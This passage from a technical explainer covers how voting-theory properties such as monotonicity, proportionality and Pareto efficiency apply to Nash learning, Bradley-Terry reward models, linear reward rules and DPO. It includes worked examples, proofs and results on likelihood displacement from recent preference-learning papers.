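| 0.1 | 49% | 53% |
| 1 | 35% | 36% |

With a weak penalty, gaining support still lowers A's probability. The effect reverses at a value of β between 0.05 and 0.1, because a stronger penalty holds the policy near the base policy, so the answers that A competes with stay almost the same. If those answers came from a fixed distribution, raising A could only improve A's R and worsen the others', and A's probability could not fall. The failure occurs only if the opponent adapts by moving probability to C once B has become a bad reply to A.

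Adding the penalty means losing other properties. Since R lies between 0 and 1, training can change the ratio between two answers' probabilities by a factor of at most e^(1/β), or about 2.7 when β = 1. A Condorcet winner that the base policy rarely gives may therefore remain rare. Neutrality also fails unless the base policy gives all answers equally often, because an answer that starts out more likely keeps an advantage unrelated to people's preferences.

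### A proportional alternative

Kim and colleagues object to Nash learning for a different reason. If 51 percent of people prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium policy without a penalty always gives that answer, and a small shift in opinion can make it always give the other. They would prefer the policy to give each answer with a probability close to the share of people who like it best. Random dictatorship does exactly this, but developers usually have only pairwise comparisons, which do not reveal first choices. For example, two people with the rankings ABC and CBA split evenly on every pair, and so do two people with BAC and CAB, but only the first group includes someone who likes A best.

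Pairwise comparisons set an upper limit on the share of people who rank a given answer first. Anyone who ranks answer A first also prefers A to every other answer, so the share who rank A first cannot exceed the share who prefer A in its worst head-to-head contest. Kim and colleagues call this upper limit u and choose each answer with probability proportional to its u.

| Answer | u before | Probability before | u after | Probability after |
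|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/17 | 8/19 (42%) | 8/17 | 8/17 (47%) |
| B | 6/17 | 6/19 (32%) | 4/17 | 4/17 (24%) |
| C | 5/17 | 5/19 (26%) | 5/17 | 5/17 (29%) |

A's probability now rises when the two voters raise A, and Kim and colleagues prove that their rule is always monotonic. This is because raising A cannot worsen any of A's results or improve any other answer's result against A, so A's u cannot fall and no other u can rise. After the change, the probabilities exactly match the shares of first places, as they do whenever the values of u add up to 1. In general, each answer's probability is at least its share of first places divided by that sum. Before the change, this guarantees each answer at least 17/19, or 89 percent, of its share of first places.

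The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. Kim and colleagues show that with M answers, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee everyone more than 2/M of a proportional share. They also limit what a group can gain by lying. If a share w of the people have the same favourite, they can never push its probability above (1 + w)/2.

A proportional rule can't always choose a Condorcet winner, because it must give some probability to every answer that anyone likes best. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards answers with a higher u. At its extreme, the rule becomes minimax, because the answer with the best worst result is the one whose worst defeat is smallest. The intermediate versions are also monotonic, because an answer's weight still increases with its own u.

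They tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Learning from a reward model and Nash learning both produced policies whose choices people preferred to a randomly chosen film about 77 percent of the time, but some people's favourite films had no chance of being chosen. The proportional rule's choices were preferred only 60 percent of the time, but it gave every film at least 49 percent of its proportional share. The pattern was similar when they fine-tuned a small language model on synthetic colour preferences. On a larger set of ordinary prompts the differences were small, which they attribute mostly to noise in how another model classified the answers. The experiments measured popularity, proportionality and, for the films, manipulation, but not monotonicity, so the case for monotonicity rests on the proof.

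The proportional rule is much more sensitive to clones than maximal lotteries are. Suppose we add a second version of A next to the first on each of the original seventeen ballots, and nine ballots rank the first version higher. Each version has a u of 8/17, so together they get 16/27 of the probability, or 59 percent, up from 42 percent for A alone. A maximal lottery gives them a combined 7/13, the same as A had before. Near-duplicates are rare among candidates for mayor, but a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Developers who choose the proportional rule for its monotonicity would first have to decide which answers count as the same.

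## Reward models as voting rules

Unlike Nash learning, the standard procedure trains the policy on the scores of a reward model. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the reward model ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. On the seventeen ballots, A therefore gets the highest reward, and keeps it after the two BAC voters raise A. This guarantee can fail when the reward has to be a simple function of an answer's features.

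### The Bradley-Terry loss and the Borda count

Suppose someone compares two answers to the same prompt and prefers y to z. If r(y) and r(z) are the rewards, the Bradley-Terry loss for this comparison is

log(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

The loss is about 0.13 if y's reward is 2 higher than z's, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if y's reward is 2 lower. Developers look for the rewards that minimize the total loss. These rewards also make the data most likely, assuming people prefer y to z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

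This assumption is usually false when people have different standards. To find out how the loss ranks answers in that case, Halpern and colleagues consider an ideal setting in which developers know P(y, z), the share of people who prefer y to z, for every pair of answers, and can give each answer any reward. Let D(z) be the probability that z comes up as the other answer in a comparison.

1. If we raise r(y) slightly, the total loss changes at a rate proportional to Σ D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)], summed over all answers z.
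2. At the minimum this rate is zero, so Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) · P(y, z). The right-hand side is y's Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers y to a random comparison answer.
3. The left-hand side is f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ D(z) · σ(t − r(z)). The function f is the same for every answer and increases with t, so an answer with a higher Borda score has a higher reward.

The equation in the second step comes from Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite rewards. If everyone prefers A to every other answer, no such minimum exists, because raising A's reward always reduces the loss. A small penalty on large rewards solves this problem and keeps the ranking the same, since it only adds another increasing term to f.

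The next table gives the rewards for the seventeen ballots when every pair comes up equally often. Only the differences between rewards matter, so we can set C's reward to 0.

| Answer | Borda points before | Reward before | Borda points after | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 0.40 | 21 | 0.56 |
| B | 18 | 0.32 | 16 | 0.16 |
| C | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

Eight of the seventeen people, or 47 percent, prefer A to C both before and after the change, but the rewards imply 60 percent before and 64 percent after. Because the majorities form a cycle, any fit gets at least one majority wrong.

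The ranking is monotonic because the Borda count is. The equation in the second step also implies the stronger result that A's lead over each other answer never shrinks when people raise A. Suppose some other answer gained more reward than A did, and let y be the answer that gained the most. Then y's reward has risen relative to A's and has not fallen relative to any other answer's, so the left-hand side of the equation is larger for y than before. But the right-hand side cannot be larger, because nobody who raised A began to prefer y to anything.

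The result still depends on which answers developers sample. If they include two versions of C, and people are evenly split between them, A gets 11 + 8 + 8 = 27 pairwise votes and B gets 6 + 12 + 12 = 30. B then has the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions of the feature space. Since these weights don't depend on anyone's preferences, the argument for monotonicity still applies.

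### Majority labels and the base policy as tie-breaker

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This replaces P(y, z) with 1 if most people prefer y and 0 if most prefer z. If all pairs come up equally often, the right-hand side of the equation depends only on how many answers y beats, so the rewards follow Copeland's ranking instead of Borda's. For example, with three ABC ballots and two BCA ballots, the individual judgments give B the highest reward, while the majority labels give it to A.

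Under majority labels, the seventeen ballots give each answer one win and one defeat, so all three rewards are equal. When the two BAC voters raise A above B, the rewards stay equal because A already beat B, so monotonicity holds only trivially.

The trained policy settles such ties. If training reaches its optimum, the policy π satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · e^(β · r(y)),

where π_base is the base policy and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. (In the formula for Nash learning, β was the strength of the penalty, so a large β there corresponds to a small one here.) When all the rewards are equal, the last factor is the same for every answer and cancels out. A base policy that gives A 20 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 50 percent will therefore give them in the same proportions after training. The base policy therefore acts as the tie-breaker, and it can violate neutrality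 here as it does in Nash learning.

When two answers' rewards differ, β determines how much the difference affects their probabilities. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the probabilities by e^(0.1β), which is about 1.1 when β is 1 and about 148 when β is 50. The next table applies this to the seventeen ballots, using the individual judgments and the same base policy.

| Answer | Base policy | β = 1, before | β = 1, after | β = 50, before | β = 50, after |
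|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | 29% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| B | 30% | 34% | 29% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| C | 50% | 41% | 42% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

With β = 1, the policy gives C most often even though C has the lowest reward. With β = 50, a Borda lead of 19 points to 18 is enough for the policy to give A almost every time.

A's probability rises in both cases, and in the ideal case it can never fall when people raise A. A's lead in reward over every other answer stays the same or grows, so the ratio of A's probability to each other answer's does not shrink, whatever the base policy and β. The standard procedure therefore satisfies the strict definition of monotonicity for lotteries, which maximal lotteries violate. This result compares two fully trained policies, so it does not show how a single extra comparison affects a network during training.

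### Rewards based on features

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it cannot store a separate number for each one. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple model of how it generalises. Each answer has a list of numerical features, which might come from a pretrained language model without its final layer. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and training chooses the weights. Ge and colleagues call this setting linear social choice and assume that each person's ranking also comes from some set of weights.

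The restriction makes some rankings impossible. If A, B and C have a single feature with the values 0, 1 and 2, either B ranks in the middle or all three tie. In general, the reward model can produce every ranking only if it has enough features for the number of answers.

Monotonicity can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Suppose there are four answers with two features each. Four of nine people rank them CADB, three BACD and two ACBD. Each ranking comes from some set of weights, as Ge and colleagues require. If we fit the two weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, A has the highest reward. But if the three BACD voters raise A to first place, making their ballots ABCD, and we fit the weights again, A no longer has the highest reward.

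| Answer | Features | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| B | (−1, 0) | −0.55 | −0.84 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| D | (0, −3) | −1.71 | −2.08 |

C overtakes A, although five of the nine voters now rank A first. The three voters moved A above B, so the fit lowers B's reward. B and C have opposite values of the first feature and the same value of the second, so lowering B raises C by the same amount. A's reward also rises, but by less, because the second feature also has to fit the comparisons with D. If the base policy gives all four answers equally often and β is 50, A's probability falls from 76 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

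With unrestricted rewards, A's lead over C could not have shrunk. The failure comes from the features, which make evidence against B count as evidence for C. Real reward models have many more features, but they also score far more answers, so similar conflicts are possible, though the example does not show how common they are.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues prove that a reward model can fail in a different way, by ranking one answer above another that everyone prefers. In social choice terms, this violates Pareto efficiency. It can happen with the Bradley-Terry loss and many other convex losses, but not when rewards are unrestricted, because the answer that everyone prefers has a higher Borda score.

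*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives the simplest explanation. Suppose one person compares three answers with features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ), where δ is tiny. The person's weights are (ε, 1), where ε is small but much larger than δ, so the person ranks a first, c second and b last. Suppose the model's two weights must form a vector of length 1.

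Answer a is far from b and c, so the weights strongly affect how well the model fits the comparisons of a with each of them. The model fits both comparisons best when almost all the weight is on the first feature. Answers b and c are so close together that their comparison barely affects the loss. The best weights are therefore close to (1, 0), which gives b a reward of 0 and c a reward of about −δ. The model ranks b above c, although the only person it learned from prefers c.

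This can happen even if developers impose no such limit, because disagreement also keeps the weights small. If some people prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, a large gap between the two rewards increases the training loss whichever reward is higher. Longer comparisons on which people disagree can then outweigh a short one on which everyone agrees.

Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. An answer could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward. They consider unanimity more relevant here than with human voters, since a handful of principles will all agree much more often than a large group of people.

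Majority labels do not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues show that a linear reward fitted to majority labels reproduces the majority ranking when one exists and some set of weights can produce it. But they also prove that every linear rule that uses only which option wins each pairwise majority vote must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference.

Their proof uses nine answers with four features. Eight of the answers have 1 or −1 in one feature and 0 in the others, and the ninth, X, has 1/5 in all four. X beats every other answer head to head, but its reward is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is always less than the largest weight (ignoring signs). One of the other eight answers has a reward equal to that largest weight, so any linear rule must rank some answer above X. For each answer that the rule might rank above X, Ge and colleagues construct five ballots that produce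 the same majorities but on which everyone ranks X above that answer. A rule that depends only on majorities gives the same ranking for all these sets of ballots, so for at least one set it ranks an answer above X even though every voter prefers X.

### A linear rule that stays monotonic

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that avoids these problems, which they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top:

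1. Consider only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
2. Put in first place the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that can come first in such a ranking.
3. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue to the bottom.

The rule is Pareto efficient by construction. If a majority ranking exists and some weights can produce it, the rule returns that ranking. If most people rank the same answer first, the rule ranks it first.

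The rule also has what Ge and colleagues call winner monotonicity, meaning that the top answer stays on top when voters raise it. Suppose A comes first. Then no answer with a better Copeland score than A can come first in any ranking the rule considers. When some voters raise A, no new answer can move ahead of it in Copeland score. Raising A may create new unanimous preferences, but all of them place A above another answer. These preferences can only rule out rankings, so the answers with better Copeland scores than A still cannot come first. They never rule out a ranking with A on top, so the rule chooses A again.

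In the nine-person example, A beats B, C and D both before and after the change, and a positive weight on the second feature alone puts A first, so the rule ranks A first both times. On the seventeen ballots, all three answers have the same Copeland score. If the features allow any of them to come first, the result depends on the order in which the rule considers tied answers.

Winner monotonicity is weaker than the property that holds with unrestricted rewards. It guarantees that A stays in first place when A gains support, but A's lead can shrink, so a policy trained on the resulting rewards could still give A less often. It also does not prevent an answer that people did not rank from overtaking A.

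Computing the rule is practical for a moderate number of answers. For each position, a program checks whether each candidate can take it, so the number of checks grows at most with the square of the number of answers. Each check is a small linear programming problem. Developers need to know only which preferences are unanimous and which answer wins each majority vote, and they could estimate both from a sample.

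Ge and colleagues also adapted other voting rules. Filling the positions by number of first-place votes instead of Copeland score also preserves winner monotonicity. Kemeny's original rule never reverses a unanimous preference, but a version restricted to rankings that some set of weights can produce can do so.

### Larger models and balanced data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that using a more flexible reward function, instead of a new rule, does not guarantee efficiency. For polynomials of any fixed degree, they construct three voters and a set of answers for which the best-fitting reward reverses a unanimous preference. Such polynomials can also fail to reproduce a majority ranking. They prove the unanimity result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of the weights. They suspect that it extends to deeper networks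 and transformers.

The counterexamples get larger as the reward model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, the construction needs d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Most of these answers fix the reward function's shape near the two answers on which everyone agrees. A flexible enough model can therefore avoid any particular failure, but models of any fixed size fail on some data.

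Hollender and Kraiczy get a better result by changing the data. Under a linear reward, the comparison between two answers depends only on the difference between their features, so they imagine comparisons whose differences all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. For weights of a given size, each voter's loss then depends only on the angle between the model's weights and the voter's own. If the model got the sign wrong for a direction that all voters like, turning its weights towards that direction could bring them closer to every voter's weights and so reduce everyone's loss. The best weights therefore respect every unanimous preference, including those about answers that nobody has compared. The proof requires at least two voters whose weights point in different directions.

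Developers need to rescale the differences to the same length, because unequal lengths can cause the failure even if the directions are perfectly balanced. Rescaling is easy, but balancing the directions is harder and may require collecting new comparisons. Even with ideal data, the model can disagree with majority preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy are not sure this is a fault, since following every majority can mean ignoring 49 percent of the voters.

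These theorems concern unanimous and majority preferences. They do not settle whether balanced data would also prevent a winner from losing after gaining support.

### Reducing violations with linear programming

Leximax Copeland cannot return a result if no set of weights respects every unanimous preference. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, handle this case by adding a separate correction to each answer's reward. A linear program chooses the weights and corrections together, making the total correction as small as possible while satisfying every unanimous preference and the majority preferences that the method retains.

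When majority preferences form a cycle, the method has to drop some of them. It orders the answers by their number of defeats, fewest first, and drops every majority preference that conflicts with this order. On the seventeen ballots each answer has one defeat, so the method breaks the tie arbitrarily. If it chooses the order A, B, C, it drops C's victory over A and puts A first. If it chooses B, C, A, it drops A's victory over B and puts B first.

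The corrections exist only for answers in the training data, so developers must score new answers with the weights alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second program that also penalises the weights for each preference they fail to satisfy without the corrections. They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups of people to discuss. Five people ranked four statements in each election, and each trial combined 500 elections, for a total of 2,000 statements with 768 features each. The table shows how many preferences the weights reversed without the corrections.

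| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% | 2,979 seconds |
| First program | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% | 309 seconds |
| Second program | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% | 722 seconds |

The improvement on unanimous preferences is more persuasive, since hardly anyone would defend reversing them. The gap on majority preferences is larger partly because the linear programs are designed to satisfy majorities directly, while the Bradley-Terry loss depends on how many people are on each side. The table also counts violations among the same preferences that the programs used to choose the weights, so it does not measure how well they would rank new statements.

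Nasipuri and colleagues call the trade-off in their second program monotone, but they mean that a heavier penalty never increases the number of violations if violations are counted exactly. Their theorems and measurements cover unanimity and majority preferences, so among these methods for linear rewards, only Ge and colleagues' leximax rules have been proved to keep the top answer first when it gains support.

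## When training on a preference lowers the preferred answer

Suppose developers add one comparison to a language model's training data, in which someone prefers answer y to answer z. If they train the model with a popular method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), it may give y less often afterwards, although we would expect it to give y more often. This can happen even though y becomes more likely relative to z.

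### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to skip the reward model. It starts from the formula for the standard procedure's best policy, π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · e^(r(y)/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty, as it was for Nash learning. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give the derivation. Solving for the reward gives

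r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_base(y)) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every answer to the prompt. Any policy therefore implies a reward for each answer. Developers can put these implied rewards straight into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant cancels:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(y)/π_base(y)) − β · log(π(z)/π_base(z))).

The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms and, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, does not directly constrain either answer's probability. If y's probability halves while z's falls to a tenth of what it was, the loss is the same as if y had become five times as likely and z had stayed the same.

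### Scores that moved the wrong way

Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, used DPO to train six Llama models on UltraFeedback, a public collection of compared answers. They used a base version and an instruct version, which already follows instructions, at each of three sizes (about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters). At each training step, they compared the scores of the chosen and rejected answers before and after the update. The update should have raised the chosen answer's score and lowered the rejected answer's, but both scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The base models behaved as expected more often than the instruct models, though the researchers call this pattern far from robust.

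Several groups had already reported in 2024 that preferred answers became less likely during training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called the effect "likelihood displacement" and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's likelihood during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Other words that gained |
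|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

In the third row, probability moved from "Yes" to "yes", which is harmless. In the other rows, some of the probability moved to words with the opposite meaning.

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They had each model write two answers to every request and labeled refusals as preferred over other answers. DPO then reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. In over 70 percent of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the model was mostly trained to favor one refusal over another.

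For long answers, the fall in probability matters less in itself. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run with 100 pairs in which the average log-probability of the preferred answers fell from −247.2 to −308.3, while that of the rejected ones fell from −258.9 to −436.9. Even at −247, the model would practically never produce that exact wording, so it matters more to users which answers gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues think the effect is often benign in general training, since DPO has improved models on many benchmarks.

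### One shared parameter

Even a model with a single adjustable number, t, can fail this way. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially this example. Answer y scores t, answer z scores 2t, and a third answer, w, always scores 0. The lead of y over z is t − 2t = −t, so the only way to increase it is to lower t, which also lowers y's score.

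For example, suppose t starts at 0, we add a penalty of t²/2 to the Bradley-Terry loss, and each answer's probability is proportional to e^score. Training on the comparison "y is better than z" lowers t to −0.40.

| Answer | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 33% | −0.40 | 32% |
| z | 0 | 33% | −0.80 | 21% |
| w | 0 | 33% | 0 | 47% |

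The main beneficiary is w, which nobody compared with anything.

A language model has billions of parameters, but the same thing can happen when y and z have a lot in common. Let g_y be the list of rates at which y's score changes with each parameter, and g_z the same for z. A small training step on the comparison changes y's score in proportion to

g_y · (g_y − g_z) = |g_y|² − g_y · g_z.

So y's score falls if g_y · g_z, its overlap with z, is larger than |g_y|². In the example, |g_y|² − g_y · g_z = 1 − 2 = −1, so the score falls. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) attributes the fall of preferred answers under DPO to the same kind of overlap, calculated from log-probabilities.

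Razin and colleagues turned this idea into a test of individual training pairs. Their similarity score is the overlap between the model's internal representations of y and z minus the squared length of y's representation. They sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the preferred answers fell in the groups with high scores, with larger drops at higher scores, and rose in the groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

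Their analysis also suggests why "Yes" can become more likely when a model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never". Training raises the probability of words whose vectors point in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Subtracting the vectors of two similar words removes most of what they share, so the remaining direction may have little to do with "No".

### Which property could hold

"Preferring y should help y" can mean several things, and Bareilles and colleagues separate them along four lines:

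- Pair or single answer: either y's lead over z should grow, or y should rise and z should fall individually.
- Score or probability: y's score can rise while its probability falls, if other answers' scores rise more.
- Small or large change: the new comparison may have a tiny weight, or there may be any number of new comparisons.
- Loss minimum or gradient step: developers may retrain the model until the loss is as low as possible, or take one step on the new comparison.

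In the one-parameter example, the pair version holds, while y fails individually in both score and probability.

The main theorem of Bareilles and colleagues guarantees the pair version for small changes. Starting from a minimum of the loss, adding "y is better than z" with a small enough weight increases y's lead over z under four conditions:

1. Every answer's score is a continuously differentiable function of the parameters.
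2. The loss and any penalty are twice continuously differentiable, and the new comparison pushes for a larger lead however large the lead already is.
3. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss, H, is positive definite, so the loss curves upwards in every direction from the minimum.
4. Some small change in the parameters would change y's lead over z.

If the new comparison has weight ε and pushes on the lead with strength a, then for small ε

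change in y's lead ≈ ε · a · (g_y − g_z)ᵀ H⁻¹ (g_y − g_z).

H⁻¹ is positive definite because H is, and the same vector appears on both sides of it, so the result is positive. For y's own score, the vector on the left is g_y instead, and the result can have either sign.

DPO's loss satisfies the second condition, but the third is difficult for a large language model to meet. The model has so many parameters that some changes to them probably don't affect the loss, and developers often stop training before reaching a minimum. The version for a gradient step is therefore more relevant, because it requires only the other three conditions and a loss without a penalty term. But it applies only to a tiny step on one comparison. A real training step usually combines many comparisons, and the others may change y's lead in the opposite direction.

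The theorem does not cover some losses. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − lead), which has a corner and stops increasing the lead once it reaches 1. IPO uses (1 − lead)², which moves the lead towards 1 from either side, so if y already leads z by 3, another comparison in y's favour reduces the lead. The theorem also excludes losses that depend on the two answers separately, such as DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues designed to stop the preferred answer's probability from falling. Such losses may still be monotonic, but this proof does not show it.

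People can also report how strongly they prefer y, for example on a scale from −1 to 1. Bareilles and colleagues prove that strengthening an existing report increases y's lead under similar conditions. But for models with linear scores, *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a new report increases y's lead only if the report is stronger than the model predicts. If y leads by 3, one such model predicts an average report of 0.67, so adding a report of 0.5 reduces the lead even though that person prefers y. This seems reasonable, since the report is evidence that the model had overestimated the lead.

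### What stronger guarantees require

Bareilles and colleagues also give sufficient conditions for stronger properties.

| Property | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| y's lead over z never shrinks, however large the change | The loss is convex in the parameters and the penalty strongly convex |
| y's score does not fall and z's does not rise, for a small change | In the matrix of influences between answers, no entry is larger than the diagonal entry in its row |
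| y's probability does not fall | y's lead over every other answer does not shrink |
| y's score does not fall after a gradient step | \|g_y\|² is larger than g_y · g_z |

The first condition typically holds when scores are weighted sums of features, as in the linear reward models of Ge and colleagues.

Each entry of the matrix in the second row measures how much a push on one answer's score moves another's. In the one-parameter example, the entries in y's row are proportional to 1 and 2, so a push on z moves y twice as much as a push on y. The matrix needs a row for every possible answer, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Bareilles and colleagues therefore consider it highly unlikely that any method of training language models on comparisons guarantees this property. A model can fail a sufficient condition and still have the property, but the Llama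 experiment gives little reason to hope so.

Unrestricted rewards have a separate parameter for each answer. They satisfy even the condition in the third row, for changes of any size, but they cannot generalise to new answers.

### Models that generalise and stay monotonic

Fageot and colleagues prove that some linear models can score new answers and still guarantee that training on a preference for y never lowers y's score. The guarantee holds with or without a penalty that keeps the scores of similar answers close together.

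They explain the result with an analogy between scores and heat. Each comparison pumps heat from z to y. Some of that heat then spreads from y to similar answers, and some escapes. The guarantee holds if the features make scores spread in this way, because the comparison then never lowers y's score.

The precise condition concerns the matrix of inner products between the answers' feature lists. Adding any positive multiple of the identity matrix to it must give a matrix whose inverse has no positive entries off the diagonal and a positive sum in every row. Fageot and colleagues call features with this property a diffusion embedding.

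To prove this, they translate such a matrix into a random walk that moves between answers and can stop at any step. A walk that starts at z must reach y before it can stop there, so it is no more likely to stop at y than a walk that starts at y. The score of y therefore responds at least as much to the push on y as to the opposite push on z, so it cannot fall.

Sorting answers into separate categories satisfies the condition. For example, a video's score might be its channel's score plus a score of its own. If someone prefers a video from one channel to a video from another, the preferred video's score cannot fall, and the comparison also provides information about other videos from both channels.

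Overlapping categories can break the guarantee. Suppose y is brief, z is brief and polite, and w is only polite, and the model scores answers using one number for brevity and one for politeness. Training on a preference for y over z lowers the number for politeness, which lowers the scores of both z and w. If earlier comparisons between y and w keep their scores close together, y's score falls too. With a squared-error loss, a standard penalty and one earlier comparison of each pair, strengthening the preference for y over z by 1 lowers z's score by 1/2, w's by 3/8 and y's by 1/8. Since y's score falls less than the other two, its probability rises if these are the only answers. But y's score falls relative to that of an answer that is neither brief nor polite.

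Developers can repair any set of features for a given pattern of comparisons by adding a separate parameter for each answer and scaling down the shared features far enough. But the more they scale down the shared features, the less the model learns about new answers.

Fageot and colleagues tested how often random features meet a slightly weaker condition that still guarantees monotonicity, using up to 15 answers and 15 features. The condition held more often with many features per answer, and much less often with many answers per feature. Adding a separate parameter for each answer made it hold noticeably more often. Language models can produce vastly more answers than they have features, so they resemble the unfavourable cases.

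A second set of experiments measured how accurately several models recovered known scores. With 25 answers and 500 comparisons, a model with both shared features and separate parameters did better than a model with only one of them. With 20 answers in 10 categories, using the categories greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed. The data were synthetic, and the best models used the same features that had generated the scores. The experiments therefore show the benefit of generalising from the right features, which developers of a real system would first have to find.

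### Attempts to stop the fall

Most other researchers have tried to reduce likelihood displacement without proving monotonicity. One approach is to filter the training data. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a term to the loss that rewards the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop, but refusal rates rose less than with the filtered data.

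Pipano and colleagues change the penalty instead. The DPO loss is the same whether the penalty for drifting from the base policy covers every possible answer or only the answers in the data. In the second case, an answer whose probability is t times its original value contributes t · log t to the penalty, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The best policy then gives every answer in the data at most 37 percent of its original probability, if some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. Their method, SquaredPO, uses (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged.

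Pipano and colleagues compared the two methods by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Under DPO, 99.63 percent of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass through the data kept becoming less likely in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO, only 4.21 percent did. After four passes, a GPT-4 judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's only 34.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for SquaredPO. SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training but hardly improved on the original model. The preferred summaries still became less likely overall under SquaredPO, though by less than under DPO. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the penalty is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

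Other proposals restrict where the probability can go. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term designed to preserve the total probability of the two answers in each pair. *ACPO* (2026), a proposal for models that process images and text, puts most of the pressure on the rejected answer. In its experiments, the preferred answer's implied reward stayed fairly steady, whereas under DPO it rose briefly and then declined.

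### How this differs from a monotonic voting rule

| | Voting rule | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Voters raise a winner on existing ballots | Developers add a comparison, or someone strengthens one |
| What stays fixed | The number of voters and the order of the other candidates | The other comparisons and, for a gradient step, the starting parameters |
| What must not happen | The winner loses | y's lead over z, its score or its probability falls |

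The guarantee for pairs is much weaker than monotonicity of a voting rule. In the seventeen-ballot example, A's lead over B grows even though A loses under instant-runoff voting, so a guarantee about that lead would hold even though monotonicity fails. Requiring that y's probability never fall is closer to the strict definition of monotonicity for lotteries.

Adding a comparison is more like adding a voter than changing an existing ballot, so a failure can also violate participation. In the one-parameter example, suppose an annotator likes y best, z second and w least, and the developers ask them to compare y and z.

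| Annotator's report | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| y is better (honest) | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| No report | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| z is better (false) | 32% | 47% | 21% |

An honest report makes this annotator's favourite answer slightly less likely and their least favourite much more likely, so they would do better to say nothing. They would also do better to lie than to report honestly, because lying moves probability from w to z and leaves y's the same as an honest report would. But an annotator who likes z least should prefer honesty to lying. The failure therefore gives some annotators a reason to misreport, depending on what they think of the answers that gain probability.

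Fageot and colleagues argue that people who notice such effects may want to withdraw their honest comparisons or report tactically, as voters sometimes do, but they did not test this. A paid annotator who contributes a few comparisons out of thousands has little influence and probably doesn't know which answers share features. The incentive is more realistic on a platform where people compare videos to influence what it recommends, since they care about the result and can watch the scores change.

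Even if monotonicity were restored, some people could gain by misreporting their preferences. Unrestricted Bradley-Terry rewards, for example, are monotonic, but they follow the Borda ranking, which is open to tactical voting.

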